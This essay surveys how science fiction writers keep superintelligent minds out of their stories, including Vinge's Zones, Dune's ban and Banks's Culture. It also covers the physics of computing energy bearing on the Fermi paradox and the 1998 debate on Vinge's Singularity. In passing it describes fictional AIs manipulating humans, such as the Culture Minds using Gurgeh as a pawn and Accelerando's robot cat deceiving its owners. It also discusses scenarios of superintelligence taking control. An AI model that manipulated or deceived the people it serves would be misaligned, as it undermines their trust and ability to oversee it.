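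Vinge's objection to bans applies to Herbert's, since anyone who secretly broke it would have an enormous advantage over rivals who kept it. Herbert relies on religious horror to keep the ban in force for ten thousand years, which seems a long time for horror to last, and he weakened the ban in the later books. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the manufacturers of the planet Ix are working on a machine to replace the navigators.

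The ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* doesn't extend to breeding superhuman people. A sisterhood has spent generations trying to breed a superhuman man, and the hero, Paul Atreides, turns out to be him. Herbert makes Paul's mind superhuman mainly by letting him see the future. He can write this because he already knows what will happen, as Doyle knew the solutions to Holmes's cases.

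### Machines that leave people room

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the superintelligence arrived long ago. It calls itself the Eschaton, and in the twenty-first century it moved nine-tenths of humanity to planets scattered over thousands of light-years. Its one important rule is that nobody may use faster-than-light ships to travel into the past, because someone might prevent the Eschaton from coming into existence. It destroys those who try. The plot concerns a backward empire whose admirals plan to win a war by sending a fleet on such a course, and the two people from Earth who want to stop them.

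Stross fits starships, empires and a god, the Eschaton, into one book. The Eschaton's motive can be stated in one sentence, so readers can see why the fleet is in danger without following the god's reasoning. The weak spot is the human hero, an engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton. Vinge's Old One needs Pham because a Power can't easily act outside the Transcend. The Eschaton has no comparable limit, and it seems to hire the engineer mostly because the novel needs a human hero.

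Iain M. Banks let people live with superintelligent machines. The Culture, the civilisation in most of his science fiction from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) onwards, is a rich and easy-going society run by Minds, artificial intelligences that far surpass humans and are fond of them. Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine, such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, would also make it clearly less able than machines without them. That objection doesn't apply to Banks's Minds, which have no such laws and look after people because they like to.

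Vinge recalled that I. J. Good had once proposed a "meta-golden rule": treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party gains. Banks assumes that his superintelligent machines would follow the rule.

Banks then has to find work for human heroes. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends Gurgeh, a brilliant player of board games, to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler by a game. He plays superbly, and afterwards learns that the Minds had arranged the whole affair and used him as a pawn. Banks makes Gurgeh's lack of control a strength of the novel, but he can't do that in every book. In *Excession* (1996) he turns to the Minds themselves, who gossip, conspire and make jokes in long exchanges of messages. They are very entertaining,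 but they are recognisably clever people with spaceships for bodies, and Banks gives up nearly all the strangeness that Vinge thought such minds would have.

### Anderson's Brain Wave

Clute names Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) as a predecessor of the Zones. Vinge admired Anderson and dedicated *A Deepness in the Sky* to him.

In Poul Anderson's Brain Wave, according to the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation (2012), "gyromagnetic action within atomic nuclei" near the centre of the galaxy has created a force field that impedes the signals between nerve cells. The field spreads outward in a cone that is now many light-years across. Earth entered the cone at the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out, and the surviving animals evolved more efficient nerves to compensate. When the solar system leaves the cone in the 1950s, their descendants' brains are suddenly free of the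 field's effect.

Johnson, who presents the podcast *Classic SF with Andy Johnson*, describes the first to benefit, a trapped rabbit that panics as trapped rabbits always have and then thinks of a way out. Soon a horse deliberately breaks its plough, and a boy doing his algebra homework gets halfway to differential calculus. Within weeks everyone is about five times as intelligent as before. Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted* follows the consequences chapter by chapter. People walk away from dull jobs, riots break out, and a new religion gathers crowds around a man who calls himself the Third Ba'al. The physicist Peter Corinth and his colleagues trace the change to the field because their electrical instruments now give slightly different readings.

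Anderson portrays these minds by insisting that greater intelligence doesn't change character. The line "Basic personality does not change" comes early in the book, and Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review Brain Wave Poul Anderson 1954* (2013) quotes a later passage in which dreamers just build higher castles and a racketeer still has no ideas beyond greed. Most of the new mental energy goes into defending old prejudices. This is shrewd, and it lets Anderson keep writing about people he understands.

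He does try to show the new minds at work by having the scientists talk in clipped fragments whose meaning depends on context. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations saw this as one of the book's problems, and doubted that most people would leave their jobs because they had become brighter, when they still had families to support.

The character who works best is Archie Brock, a farmhand whom his neighbours had thought simple. He becomes a genius by the old standard, but everyone else has become more intelligent too, so he is still slow by comparison. He runs the farm with a dog, an elephant and two chimpanzees, and has to kill a sheep when the other sheep are clever enough to understand what happened to it. At the end most of humanity leaves for the stars, and the Earth passes to Archie, others like him, and the animals. Anderson's novel therefore ends with the arrangement that the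 Zones start from, in which the greater minds are elsewhere and the story stays with someone a reader can follow.

Vinge kept the idea that something about the galactic centre impedes thought, and Clute says that Vinge rearranged Anderson's "slightly arbitrary escape" into a three-dimensional geography. In *Brain Wave*, a planet's intelligence depends on whether it is inside the cone, and a star can drift in or out as it goes round the galaxy. In the Zones, intelligence depends mainly on distance from the centre. A star on a roughly circular orbit stays at much the same distance, so Earth will not drift out of the Slow Zone. Characters can choose to leave, but they have to build a ship and know which way to steer it.

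Vinge also replaced Anderson's handicap with a limit on how intelligent minds can become. Leaving Anderson's field makes people brilliant only because their ancestors evolved better nerves to compensate for it. When Corinth explores nearby space in the first starship, he finds intelligent life on 14 of 19 Earthlike planets, but none of it is more advanced than humans used to be. Those species never had the handicap, so they never needed better nerves. Vinge's humans don't become brilliant in this way when they move up to the Beyond. Their machines improve far more than they do, whereas Anderson's field acts chiefly on brains. Anderson's people become the cleverest species they know of, but humans in *A Fire Upon the Deep* are minor figures, and Clute calls them an ageing species.

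Anderson's starship can also fly faster than light on either side of the boundary. On its maiden voyage it runs back into the cone, and Corinth and his companion feel their new intelligence drain away while they are at the controls of a ship they can no longer understand. They get out and recover, but return to Earth months late. The same thing happens to Pham's twenty ships in the Depths, with a worse outcome. Vinge's innovation was to make the drive fail along with advanced machine thought.

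The two books differ most over whether their characters are right to impose a limit. While Corinth is away, a group that includes a Russian officer, a Hindu mystic and a French philosopher plans to launch a generator that would put the field back around the Earth and return everyone to what they were. Felix Mandelbaum, a union official who has become one of the most powerful people on the planet, stops them and tells them they are mad to think a few people may decide for the whole race. Pham's weapon does to thousands of light-years what this group wanted to do to one planet, and Pham is the hero. The angry children in *The Children of the Sky* make much the same complaint about Pham as Mandelbaum makes about the group.

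### A city with zones

Alastair Reynolds came closest to Vinge's device in *Terminal World* (2010), and reviewers compared the two. In each of Reynolds's zones, machines work only up to a certain level of technology, and a zone can be as small as a district. Thirty million people live on Spearpoint, a gigantic spire whose neighbourhoods rise from Horsetown through Steamville and Neon Heights to the Celestial Levels, home to winged posthumans called angels. A gun or engine that works on one side of a boundary may jam on the other, and people fall ill when they cross unless they take drugs.

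Reynolds shows the limits in one scene. Airships crossing a wasteland pass over the wreck of an aeroplane, then propeller planes, then biplanes and triplanes, and finally gliders. Somebody long ago had apparently tried to get deeper into the wasteland by sending simpler and simpler aircraft. Vinge shows a similar decline within a single ship as its software gets worse.

The boundaries in *Terminal World* also move, and one child can shift them. She kills a cyborg loose aboard an airship by lowering the zone around it until its machinery stops. But Reynolds isn't trying to solve Vinge's problem. His zones limit bodies and machines much more than minds, and the angels are similar enough to humans that the hero, Quillon, is an angel disguised as one. The zones give Reynolds wonderful mixtures of technology, and his story doesn't depend on keeping superintelligences out.

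### Letting the greater mind speak

A few writers have avoided such tricks and tried to give the superhuman mind a voice. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem did so in *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981. The American military builds a computer to plan its wars, but the computer finds strategy dull and lectures on philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead. It tells its audience that living things exist to carry the genetic code, and that people are wrong to think the code exists to make them.

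In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a superintelligent computer lectures to humans. The lecture form is clever because the machine is simplifying for its listeners, so whatever we understand is only what it thinks we can follow. The arguments are still Lem's, and a reader may disagree with them. Lem seems to have known that the lectures had to end in silence. GOLEM eventually stops speaking, and a more advanced computer called HONEST ANNIE never bothered to speak to people at all.

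Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is very nearly the story that Vinge planned in 1962. Its narrator, Leon, suffered brain damage when he nearly drowned. He receives a hormone that regrows his neurons, and further doses make him far more intelligent than any human being. Chiang describes the form of Leon's thoughts and leaves out most of their content. For example, Leon designs a new language because no existing one can express what he wants to say, and we learn its purpose without seeing a sentence of it. He then fights another patient who has had the same treatment, and the other man kills him with a spoken word that Leon's own mind turns into an instruction to destroy itself. Readers know the word, which is the story's title, but not how it works. The story's short length helps, because a whole novel of reported brilliance would probably become tiresome.

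Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a soft one that lasts decades or more. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) describes a soft takeoff. Its nine linked stories follow three generations of one family from the early twenty-first century, while the minds that descend from humanity dismantle the inner planets to build computers. Stross keeps the story on the family as it falls behind. By the later chapters, nobody can take part in the new economy and remain human, and the family's robot cat has become far cleverer than its owners and has been manipulating them for years. Stross writes the run-up more densely than the other writers in this section, but he follows the refugees once the greater minds have taken over.

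### A galaxy fit for stories

| Device | Example | What it permits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | *The Peace War* | Old and new machines side by side in a familiar place | Time, because the survivors rebuild |
| Prohibition | *Dune* | A vast empire that depends on people | Plausibility, because cheating pays |
| A superintelligence with one rule | *Singularity Sky* | Starships and a god with a simple motive | A good reason for the god to need people |
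| Benevolence | The Culture | Daily life alongside greater minds | Much of the minds' strangeness, and much of what human heroes could achieve |
| Escape from a field | *Brain Wave* | The change itself, seen from many lives | A lasting setting, because the escape happens once |
| Zones of technology | *Terminal World* | Several eras in one city | Any real encounter with superintelligence |
| Direct speech | *Golem XIV*, "Understand" | The greater mind as a character | Length, and ideas beyond the author's own |
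| Staying with those left behind | *Accelerando* | The approach to the Singularity in close detail | The victors' side of the story |
| Zones of Thought | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Every level of mind at once, for as long as the author likes | Any claim that the setting is our real future |

Clute's judgement that only Vinge built a galaxy fit for stories applies to Stross and Reynolds as well as Banks. By 2020 he thought "a describable universe within which stories can be told" had come to seem like a dream, because the real world had become so hard to describe.

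Banks's setting has produced far more novels, with nine about the Culture to Vinge's three about the Zones, but Clute's case is stronger on what holds the setting together. Banks's *Matter* (2008) has a kingdom with steam engines and a king's murder to avenge in the same galaxy as the Minds, so he needs a hierarchy of alien guardians and agreements to explain why nobody more advanced steps in. Vinge has much less to explain when Woodcarver's army marches on Steel's castle, because the Powers are thousands of light-years above and could hardly think down there if they came.

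## Whether thought could depend on place in the real galaxy

Banks needed treaties to explain why nobody more advanced steps into his steam-age kingdom. Our galaxy poses a similar puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old enough for an earlier civilisation to have crossed it many times over, yet astronomers have found no trace of one. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) traces the idea back to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, decades earlier. The usual answers are that intelligent life is extremely rare or that something stops civilisations before they spread.

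When McCauley interviewed Vinge in 2009, he took the Zones to be another answer. The idea is attractive because anyone who becomes very advanced leaves for the Beyond or the Transcend, and those who stay in the Slow Zone take centuries to get anywhere. But the Zones don't stop light. In the novel, Powers have existed for billions of years, so Earth's telescopes should be able to see the glow of their machinery, unless they waste very little energy.

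Vinge had no answer to the paradox and didn't offer the Zones as one, but he called the paradox the "space-like analog" of speculation about our own future. He had told Blaschke in 2003 that the paradox and the Singularity were almost "the dual of each other". Mathematicians call two problems dual when swapping their basic terms turns one into the other, and here the terms are space and time. We can't see what becomes of our own civilisation after the Singularity, and we can't see any other civilisation that has already been through it. A clear sighting of one would therefore tell us something about both the paradox and the Singularity.

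Vinge invented the law that makes thought depend on place. In real physics, however, the energy needed for computing depends on temperature, and some parts of the galaxy are much colder than others.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer can't forget anything for free. A memory cell that stores one bit is in one of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possibilities have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, has fallen by *k* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses. At a temperature *T*, that takes a minimum amount of heat:

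*E* = *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, one hundredth as much. A step that can be reversed, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, has no such minimum.

According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), nobody tested the principle for five decades. Experimenters then learned to hold a microscopic bead in laser light and push it between two positions that represented 0 and 1. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) calls the limit unattainable in practice but says that experiments have come remarkably close to it. Ordinary computers in 2012 used about a billion times the minimum energy, so their builders had far easier ways to save energy than moving somewhere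 cold.

Cooling a computer saves energy only if its surroundings are cold, because a refrigerator uses up the saving. Suppose you cool a perfect computer to 3 kelvin in a room at 300. Each erasure now releases one hundredth of the heat, but an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to pump each joule of that heat out into the room. The total is exactly what the computer would have used without cooling.

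### The cold edge of the Milky Way

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, published in 2006, applied this to the whole galaxy. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They thought the Fermi paradox had become more serious, partly because calculations showed that the typical Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than ours. They assumed that advanced civilisations usually become machines and care a great deal about processing information efficiently. Their argument then runs as follows:

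1. A solid object drifting between the stars warms up until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs from starlight.
2. Starlight gets fainter towards the edge of the galaxy, so the object is colder there.
3. A computer on a colder object can do more with each joule.
4. Civilisations that want to compute will therefore tend to move outward.

Far enough out, the galaxy is effectively a single point of light, so the starlight reaching an object falls as 1/*R*², where *R* is its distance from the galaxy. The heat the object gives off depends on the fourth power of its temperature. Its temperature therefore falls as 1/√*R*, and the computing it can do per joule rises as √*R*, doubling when the distance quadruples. Exploding stars are also rarer farther out. Matter is scarcer too, and Ćirković and Bradbury thought this would set the outer limit of the migration.

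They expected to find such civilisations in a ring around the edge of the galaxy, compact and stable like city-states, with little reason to talk to us. They predicted that radio searches of nearby stars would keep finding nothing, and recommended looking for waste heat instead, including at the edges of other spiral galaxies.

Ćirković and Bradbury cite *A Fire Upon the Deep* and find it striking that Vinge had already put advanced civilisations at the fringes of the Milky Way, "though without the thermodynamical rationale". They compare the regions beyond his Zone boundaries to the cold regions in their own paper.

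The gain is in the same direction as in the novels, but much smaller than the argument suggests. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, notes that the same logic applies inside every planetary system. The table applies Landauer's formula, at his temperatures, to an ideal machine that erases 10²² bits a second.

| Where the machine is | Temperature | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room on Earth | 300 K | 29 watts |
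| 100 times as far from the Sun as Earth is | 28 K | 2.7 watts |
| 550 times as far | 12 K | 1.1 watts |
| Between the stars, in our part of the galaxy | 3.5 to 4 K | 0.33 to 0.38 watts |
| Far from any galaxy | 2.7 K | 0.26 watts |

Nearly all the reduction in the energy needed for computing comes from getting away from the Sun. Travelling tens of thousands of light-years further, to the galaxy's edge, would cut the remaining energy use by a third at most, because radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps everything at 2.7 kelvin or above. Ćirković and Bradbury knew about this limit, but an object between the stars near us is already close to it.

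A civilisation might not want to run its computers cold, because they would have to be enormous. Getting rid of one watt of heat takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 kelvin and 425 square metres at 12. Garrett discusses a 2023 analysis by Jason Wright, which concluded that a civilisation short of building material does better with hot machines close to its star. Garrett replies that energy would be scarcer than material for a long-lived civilisation, since the outer parts of planetary systems are full of debris to build with. He admits that nobody can settle in advance which shortage would matter more. He also points out that astronomers have mostly searched for waste heat at 100 to 600 kelvin, and could now check old observations of nearby stars for colder sources.

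### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, looked for the advantage in time instead of place. The background radiation cools as the universe expands. They calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the expansion itself. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The energy in the Earth's mass, saved until then, could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today.

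So a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should spread out early, secure its resources and go to sleep. The authors call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that aestivate, or sleep through a hot season. On this view, we see no aliens because most of them are waiting. They can't avoid erasing bits by using only reversible steps, because even the best computer makes errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasure.

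The full gain of 10³⁰ is hardly usable. At the final temperature, a civilisation as big as a supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters) would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. A more realistic machine would run at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background will reach in 270 billion years. It would still get nearly three hundred million times as much computing per joule as today.

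The hypothesis has a harder problem as a solution to the paradox, since a single civilisation that stayed awake and spread would undermine it. Sandberg and colleagues answer that the sleepers would leave machines to stop younger civilisations from wasting matter, for instance by banning self-replicating probes. This would be difficult, because the machines would have to keep order over enormous distances without being noticed. Sandberg and colleagues also propose a test. Sleepers who valued every kind of mass and energy should be preventing galaxies from colliding and losing material, and astronomers would probably see them doing it. Astronomers have seen no sign of this, which counts against sleepers of that sort.

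The paper quotes H. P. Lovecraft but doesn't cite Vinge. The reply, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019), doesn't cite Vinge either. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had worked out much of the theory of reversible computing that both papers use.

Their objection is that Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the heat goes into one particular place, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the place must be the background radiation. Suppose a civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold one. An engine running on the temperature difference can power the erasure of bits, and the cold rock can take up the entropy, until the rocks are equally warm. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the rocks were to begin with, not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation loses nothing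 by doing the work today.

Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought all of it to one temperature. Bennett and colleagues conclude that, until then, the cooling of the universe is a reason to seize as much matter as possible. A civilisation that did so would be more conspicuous than a sleeping one.

I find the reply convincing about the universe as it is now, which is full of hot stars and cold planets. Sandberg confirmed to the three critics that they had summarised his argument fairly. The critics concede that a more realistic model of the far future might upset both sides' calculations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats the hypothesis as disputed, noting criticism of its physics and of what the sleepers would miss by waiting.

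The same reasoning weakens the case for moving to the edge of the galaxy, although Bennett and colleagues don't discuss it. A civilisation living off its own hot and cold rocks could do that anywhere. Cold surroundings still help a civilisation that lives on starlight, because it has to radiate its waste heat into the sky as fast as the light comes in.

### What a traveller would notice

Throughout a journey towards the centre of the real galaxy, the hospital ship's intelligent machine would still invent treatments that the doctor couldn't follow, as long as it had enough power. Even if the starlight there were a hundred times as strong as it is around here, a drifting object would warm only to about 10 kelvin. A machine like the one in the table would then need about one watt instead of a third of a watt. The doctor's brain would stay at 37 degrees Celsius, so the temperature outside wouldn't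 affect her thinking.

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It rises in proportion to temperature, with no sharp boundaries like those between the Zones. A mind in a hotter place can use more energy or think more slowly, but in the Slow Zone no amount of energy would make a machine conscious. In our galaxy, Pham's plan to go to the centre would have been a good one because of the energy from the crowded stars there.

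Some materials come close to having a border in space where their properties change. Niobium loses all its electrical resistance below 9.3 kelvin, and Garrett calculates that an object orbiting the Sun gets that cold about 900 times as far out as Earth. Circuits that depend on this would work only beyond that distance. But engineers can make them work closer to the Sun by refrigerating them, as laboratories on Earth do, while a Qeng Ho engineer has no equipment that would overcome the limits of the Slow Zone.

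If the Zones were real, the laws of nature would have to vary from place to place. Astronomers have tested this for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electric force and so governs atoms, nerve cells and computer chips. Hees, Do and colleagues (2020), in *Search for a Variation of the Fine Structure*, studied the light of five giant stars close to the black hole at the galactic centre, deep in what would be the Unthinking Depths. A star's motion shifts all the lines in its spectrum by the same proportion, but a different constant would shift some lines more than others. They found that the constant there matches its value on Earth to within about one part in a hundred thousand. This doesn't rule out an unknown law that acts on thought alone, but such a law would have to stop a brain from working without changing its chemistry.

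Gravity does make the speed of thought depend on place. Clocks run slower near a large mass, and so does everything else, including brains. By Hees and colleagues' estimates for their stars, a clock there would lose little more than a minute a year to the black hole's gravity. To halve the speed of thought, you would have to hover about four million kilometres above the black hole's edge, assuming it doesn't spin. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers civilisations that settle around the black hole for this effect. They would think as well as anyone else, and would find that messages from the rest of the galaxy came in unusually fast.

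## The 1998 debate on whether the world after the Singularity is unknowable

Nothing in physics resembles the Slow Zone, so if someone builds a greater mind on Earth, it will be able to think here. It therefore matters in practice whether people can know anything about such a mind in advance. Vinge had called the world after the Singularity unknowable and compared our chances of understanding superhuman minds to a goldfish's chances of understanding us.

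In 1998 the American economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the Singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists them all, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who didn't take part. Thirteen people, including Hanson, sent comments, and Vinge answered them one by one. For two weeks in September anyone could then join in on the mailing list of the Extropians, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The group's magazine, *Extropy Online*, published the results, and an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted much of the exchange in 2013.

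Several contributors disliked the word "unknowable" because it discouraged discussion. Anders Sandberg had complained that people ended arguments by saying that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers appeal to the will of God. Hanson agreed, saying that Vinge's fans even rebuked others for trying to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, thought that people were using the word "Singularity" for three claims: that progress might become almost vertical, that someone might create superintelligence, and that the world afterwards might be unpredictable. He pointed out that the third claim could be false even if the others were true, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition.

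### What a forecaster could still say

Bostrom took unpredictability to mean that we know little about the world after the Singularity and cannot learn more. If that were so, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the results of any action. This argument shows only that the claim is discouraging, not that it is false, so he also offered some predictions.

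Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a sphere expanding at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Most importantly, people would build the first one and could choose its values. Bostrom imagined a fairly short list of values that influential people might hold. Each would lead to a different end state, in which matter is arranged to contain as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Once history had started down one of these "tracks", it would continue to that end state.

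The empty sky means that no expanding sphere began early enough and close enough to have reached us. One could still be on its way, since anything moving that fast would arrive soon after we first saw it. The forecast based on values is less secure, because it fails if the builders get the values wrong. Bostrom recognized this possibility, but treated it as an accident that would require a serious mistake.

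Bostrom also admitted that such a forecast might leave us understanding very little. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do it, and we couldn't imagine what the pleasure would feel like. He accepted that in this respect posthumans might be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish.

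Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that a prediction only has to do better than treating every future as equally likely. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability. Hanson had said much the same on the mailing list two months earlier, in reply to Eugene Leitl. Leitl had argued that if 2098 falls after the Singularity, a forecast of it made in 1998 is essentially no better than one made in 1898, because only the laws of physics rule anything out. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson replied that a forecaster can be more accurate without being able to rule anything out safely.

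Nielsen thought that physics and mathematics rule out more than Leitl supposed. If relativity is right, a faster-than-light signal could be sent into the past, so a superintelligence probably could not send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer to solve efficiently. One is working out the output of an enormous circuit from a very short description of it, and Nielsen believed that quantum computers could not solve it efficiently either. Researchers could keep finding limits like these without knowing what any future machine will look like.

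Vinge recalled having said somewhere, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal that a human can state and objectively check. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. This did little to weaken the claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable, because someone can know that some goals are unattainable without being able to predict what its inhabitants will do. Nielsen was also unsure how much anyone could say about the politics and economics of a world with superintelligence, and remarked that "understanding does not necessarily imply predictability".

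Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He argued that humans and bacteria both have a claim to dominate the Earth, but mostly need different things from it. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, though second- and third-rate ones might still be stuck on Earth with humans. He added that people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature, and gave the Zones as an example.

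Yudkowsky (1998), one of the thirteen, pursues this thought in *Singularity Analysis*, a long sequel to his comment. He lists the ways an author or the universe might keep superintelligences from interfering with people, and rates the Zones "not plausible" outside fiction. But he also invents an explanation for them, in which the Zones might be a single vast mind whose centre lies in the Unthinking Depths, where it uses up whatever thought depends on. On this account, the Powers disappear after ten years because they have learned how to join the mind, and the Blight could kill Old One because it had been stealing the supply.

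### Whether the world would change overnight

The philosopher Max More, who had helped found the Extropian movement, disputed how fast the change would happen. He was sure that people would eventually build machines as intelligent as themselves, but doubted that those machines would quickly produce far more intelligent ones. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

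If More was right, the future would be easier to forecast, because the slowest parts of the economy would set the pace and economists know something about those. But a greater mind would be no easier to understand, so his argument doesn't rebut Vinge's deeper claim. It implies only that the claim would start to matter later.

Hanson made a related objection. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet hardware hadn't improved any faster, because the design problems had become harder too. In 2026, Chan and colleagues tried to measure the same competing effects of better researchers and harder problems.

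Vinge still expected a very fast transition. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, quoted Vinge's reason, that machines can run simulations faster than our biological hardware can. Vinge told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", and he hoped for one.

Vinge also described how More could turn out to be right. If the Singularity had not happened by 2050, he imagined, analysts would explain the failure with "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law describes the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Under the counterpoint, the best software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same small improvement, and each attempt at something larger fails. Vinge was describing a future in which people would come to believe this rule, not claiming that it was true.

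He proposed judging whether the Singularity was coming by how programmers built systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable methods closer to biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the strongest systems in animal terms. Engineers now train large neural networks instead of programming their behaviour line by line, which is close to what he had in mind, although it became the leading method somewhat later than he guessed. His forecast concerned the approach to the Singularity, so it didn't require anyone to predict what would follow.

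### Goldfish and insects

Hanson mainly objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that nobody can understand a mind much higher up. He thought that a goldfish fails to understand us specifically because it can't handle abstract ideas at all, while humans can because they have language. Even a stupid computer can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. People had learned a good deal about quantum computers within a few years of thinking seriously about them. A new kind of mind might require concepts that we don't have yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

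Hanson added that a single person can hold only so much in mind, but a group can understand things that no member does. Future individuals might even be simpler than we are, as parts of a larger system, and so easier to understand individually. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, and disagreed with Vinge that there is a point beyond which we can't see at all.

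Hanson's argument is about understanding the Singularity after it happens. It gives forecasters no way to acquire the new concepts early, and no one can explain those concepts until someone has them. Understanding also requires an explainer who is willing to go slowly, and a superintelligence might have no more interest in teaching us than we have in teaching our goldfish.

Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He gave several points for his intuition, then apologised for them because they relied on assumptions about superhuman minds, especially that such minds would resemble networks of computers. In a message of 7 September, Hanson quoted the reply's phrase "styles of cognition possible to higher technologies that are radically different from ours" and granted that such styles might exist.

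Hal Finney argued that we might be able to predict posthumans without understanding them. The collection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opens with his message about the claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects may not understand anything, he wrote, so a fair comparison has to ask how well their instincts work around people. They work rather well. A butterfly flies away from any large animal, which is the right response to a child with a net. Lice, ants and cockroaches have flourished around humans without knowing what a human is. We might do as well with posthumans, predicting the few things about them that affect us and missing everything else.

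But Finney's examples are all survivors. Lice had a very long time to adapt to people, and a great many died in the process. The dodo's instincts worked equally well on its island, but sailors wiped it out within a century of arriving. A forecaster thinking about the first superintelligence is closer to the dodo's position, because the forecast has to be right without any practice.

### What Vinge kept

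In his reply, Vinge reduced the Singularity to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would produce kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this a mild form of the idea and thought it was still very credible.

"Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable". Vinge also explained that he had never meant the word "singularity" to imply that anything becomes infinite. But he did not withdraw the claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable. He told Hanson that his intuition still favoured it, even though a "more level-headed view" had seemed more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

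On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would use the results of an enormous society of simpler processes, as people use the results of unconscious processes in their own brains. From outside, it would look like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. A novelist could write such a character, and Vinge had perhaps partly done so with Pham and his godshatter.

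Vinge attached an essay from 1996 to show one form that the strangeness might take. Bacteria exchange genes across a huge range of types, so a useful adaptation can outlast the strain that developed it. He thought companies were similar, because a failed firm's staff take their knowledge elsewhere. He then imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that merge to work on a hard problem and afterwards separate into smaller minds, perhaps of human size. Losing a competition would not mean dying. He thought such a world could be kind, but it would take away "the notion of persistent self", on which most of us base everything else.

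Vinge explains all this in a couple of pages, and readers can follow it, but they can't imagine being one of those souls. The scenario therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about goldfish. We might describe such minds correctly from outside and still have no idea how the world seems to them.

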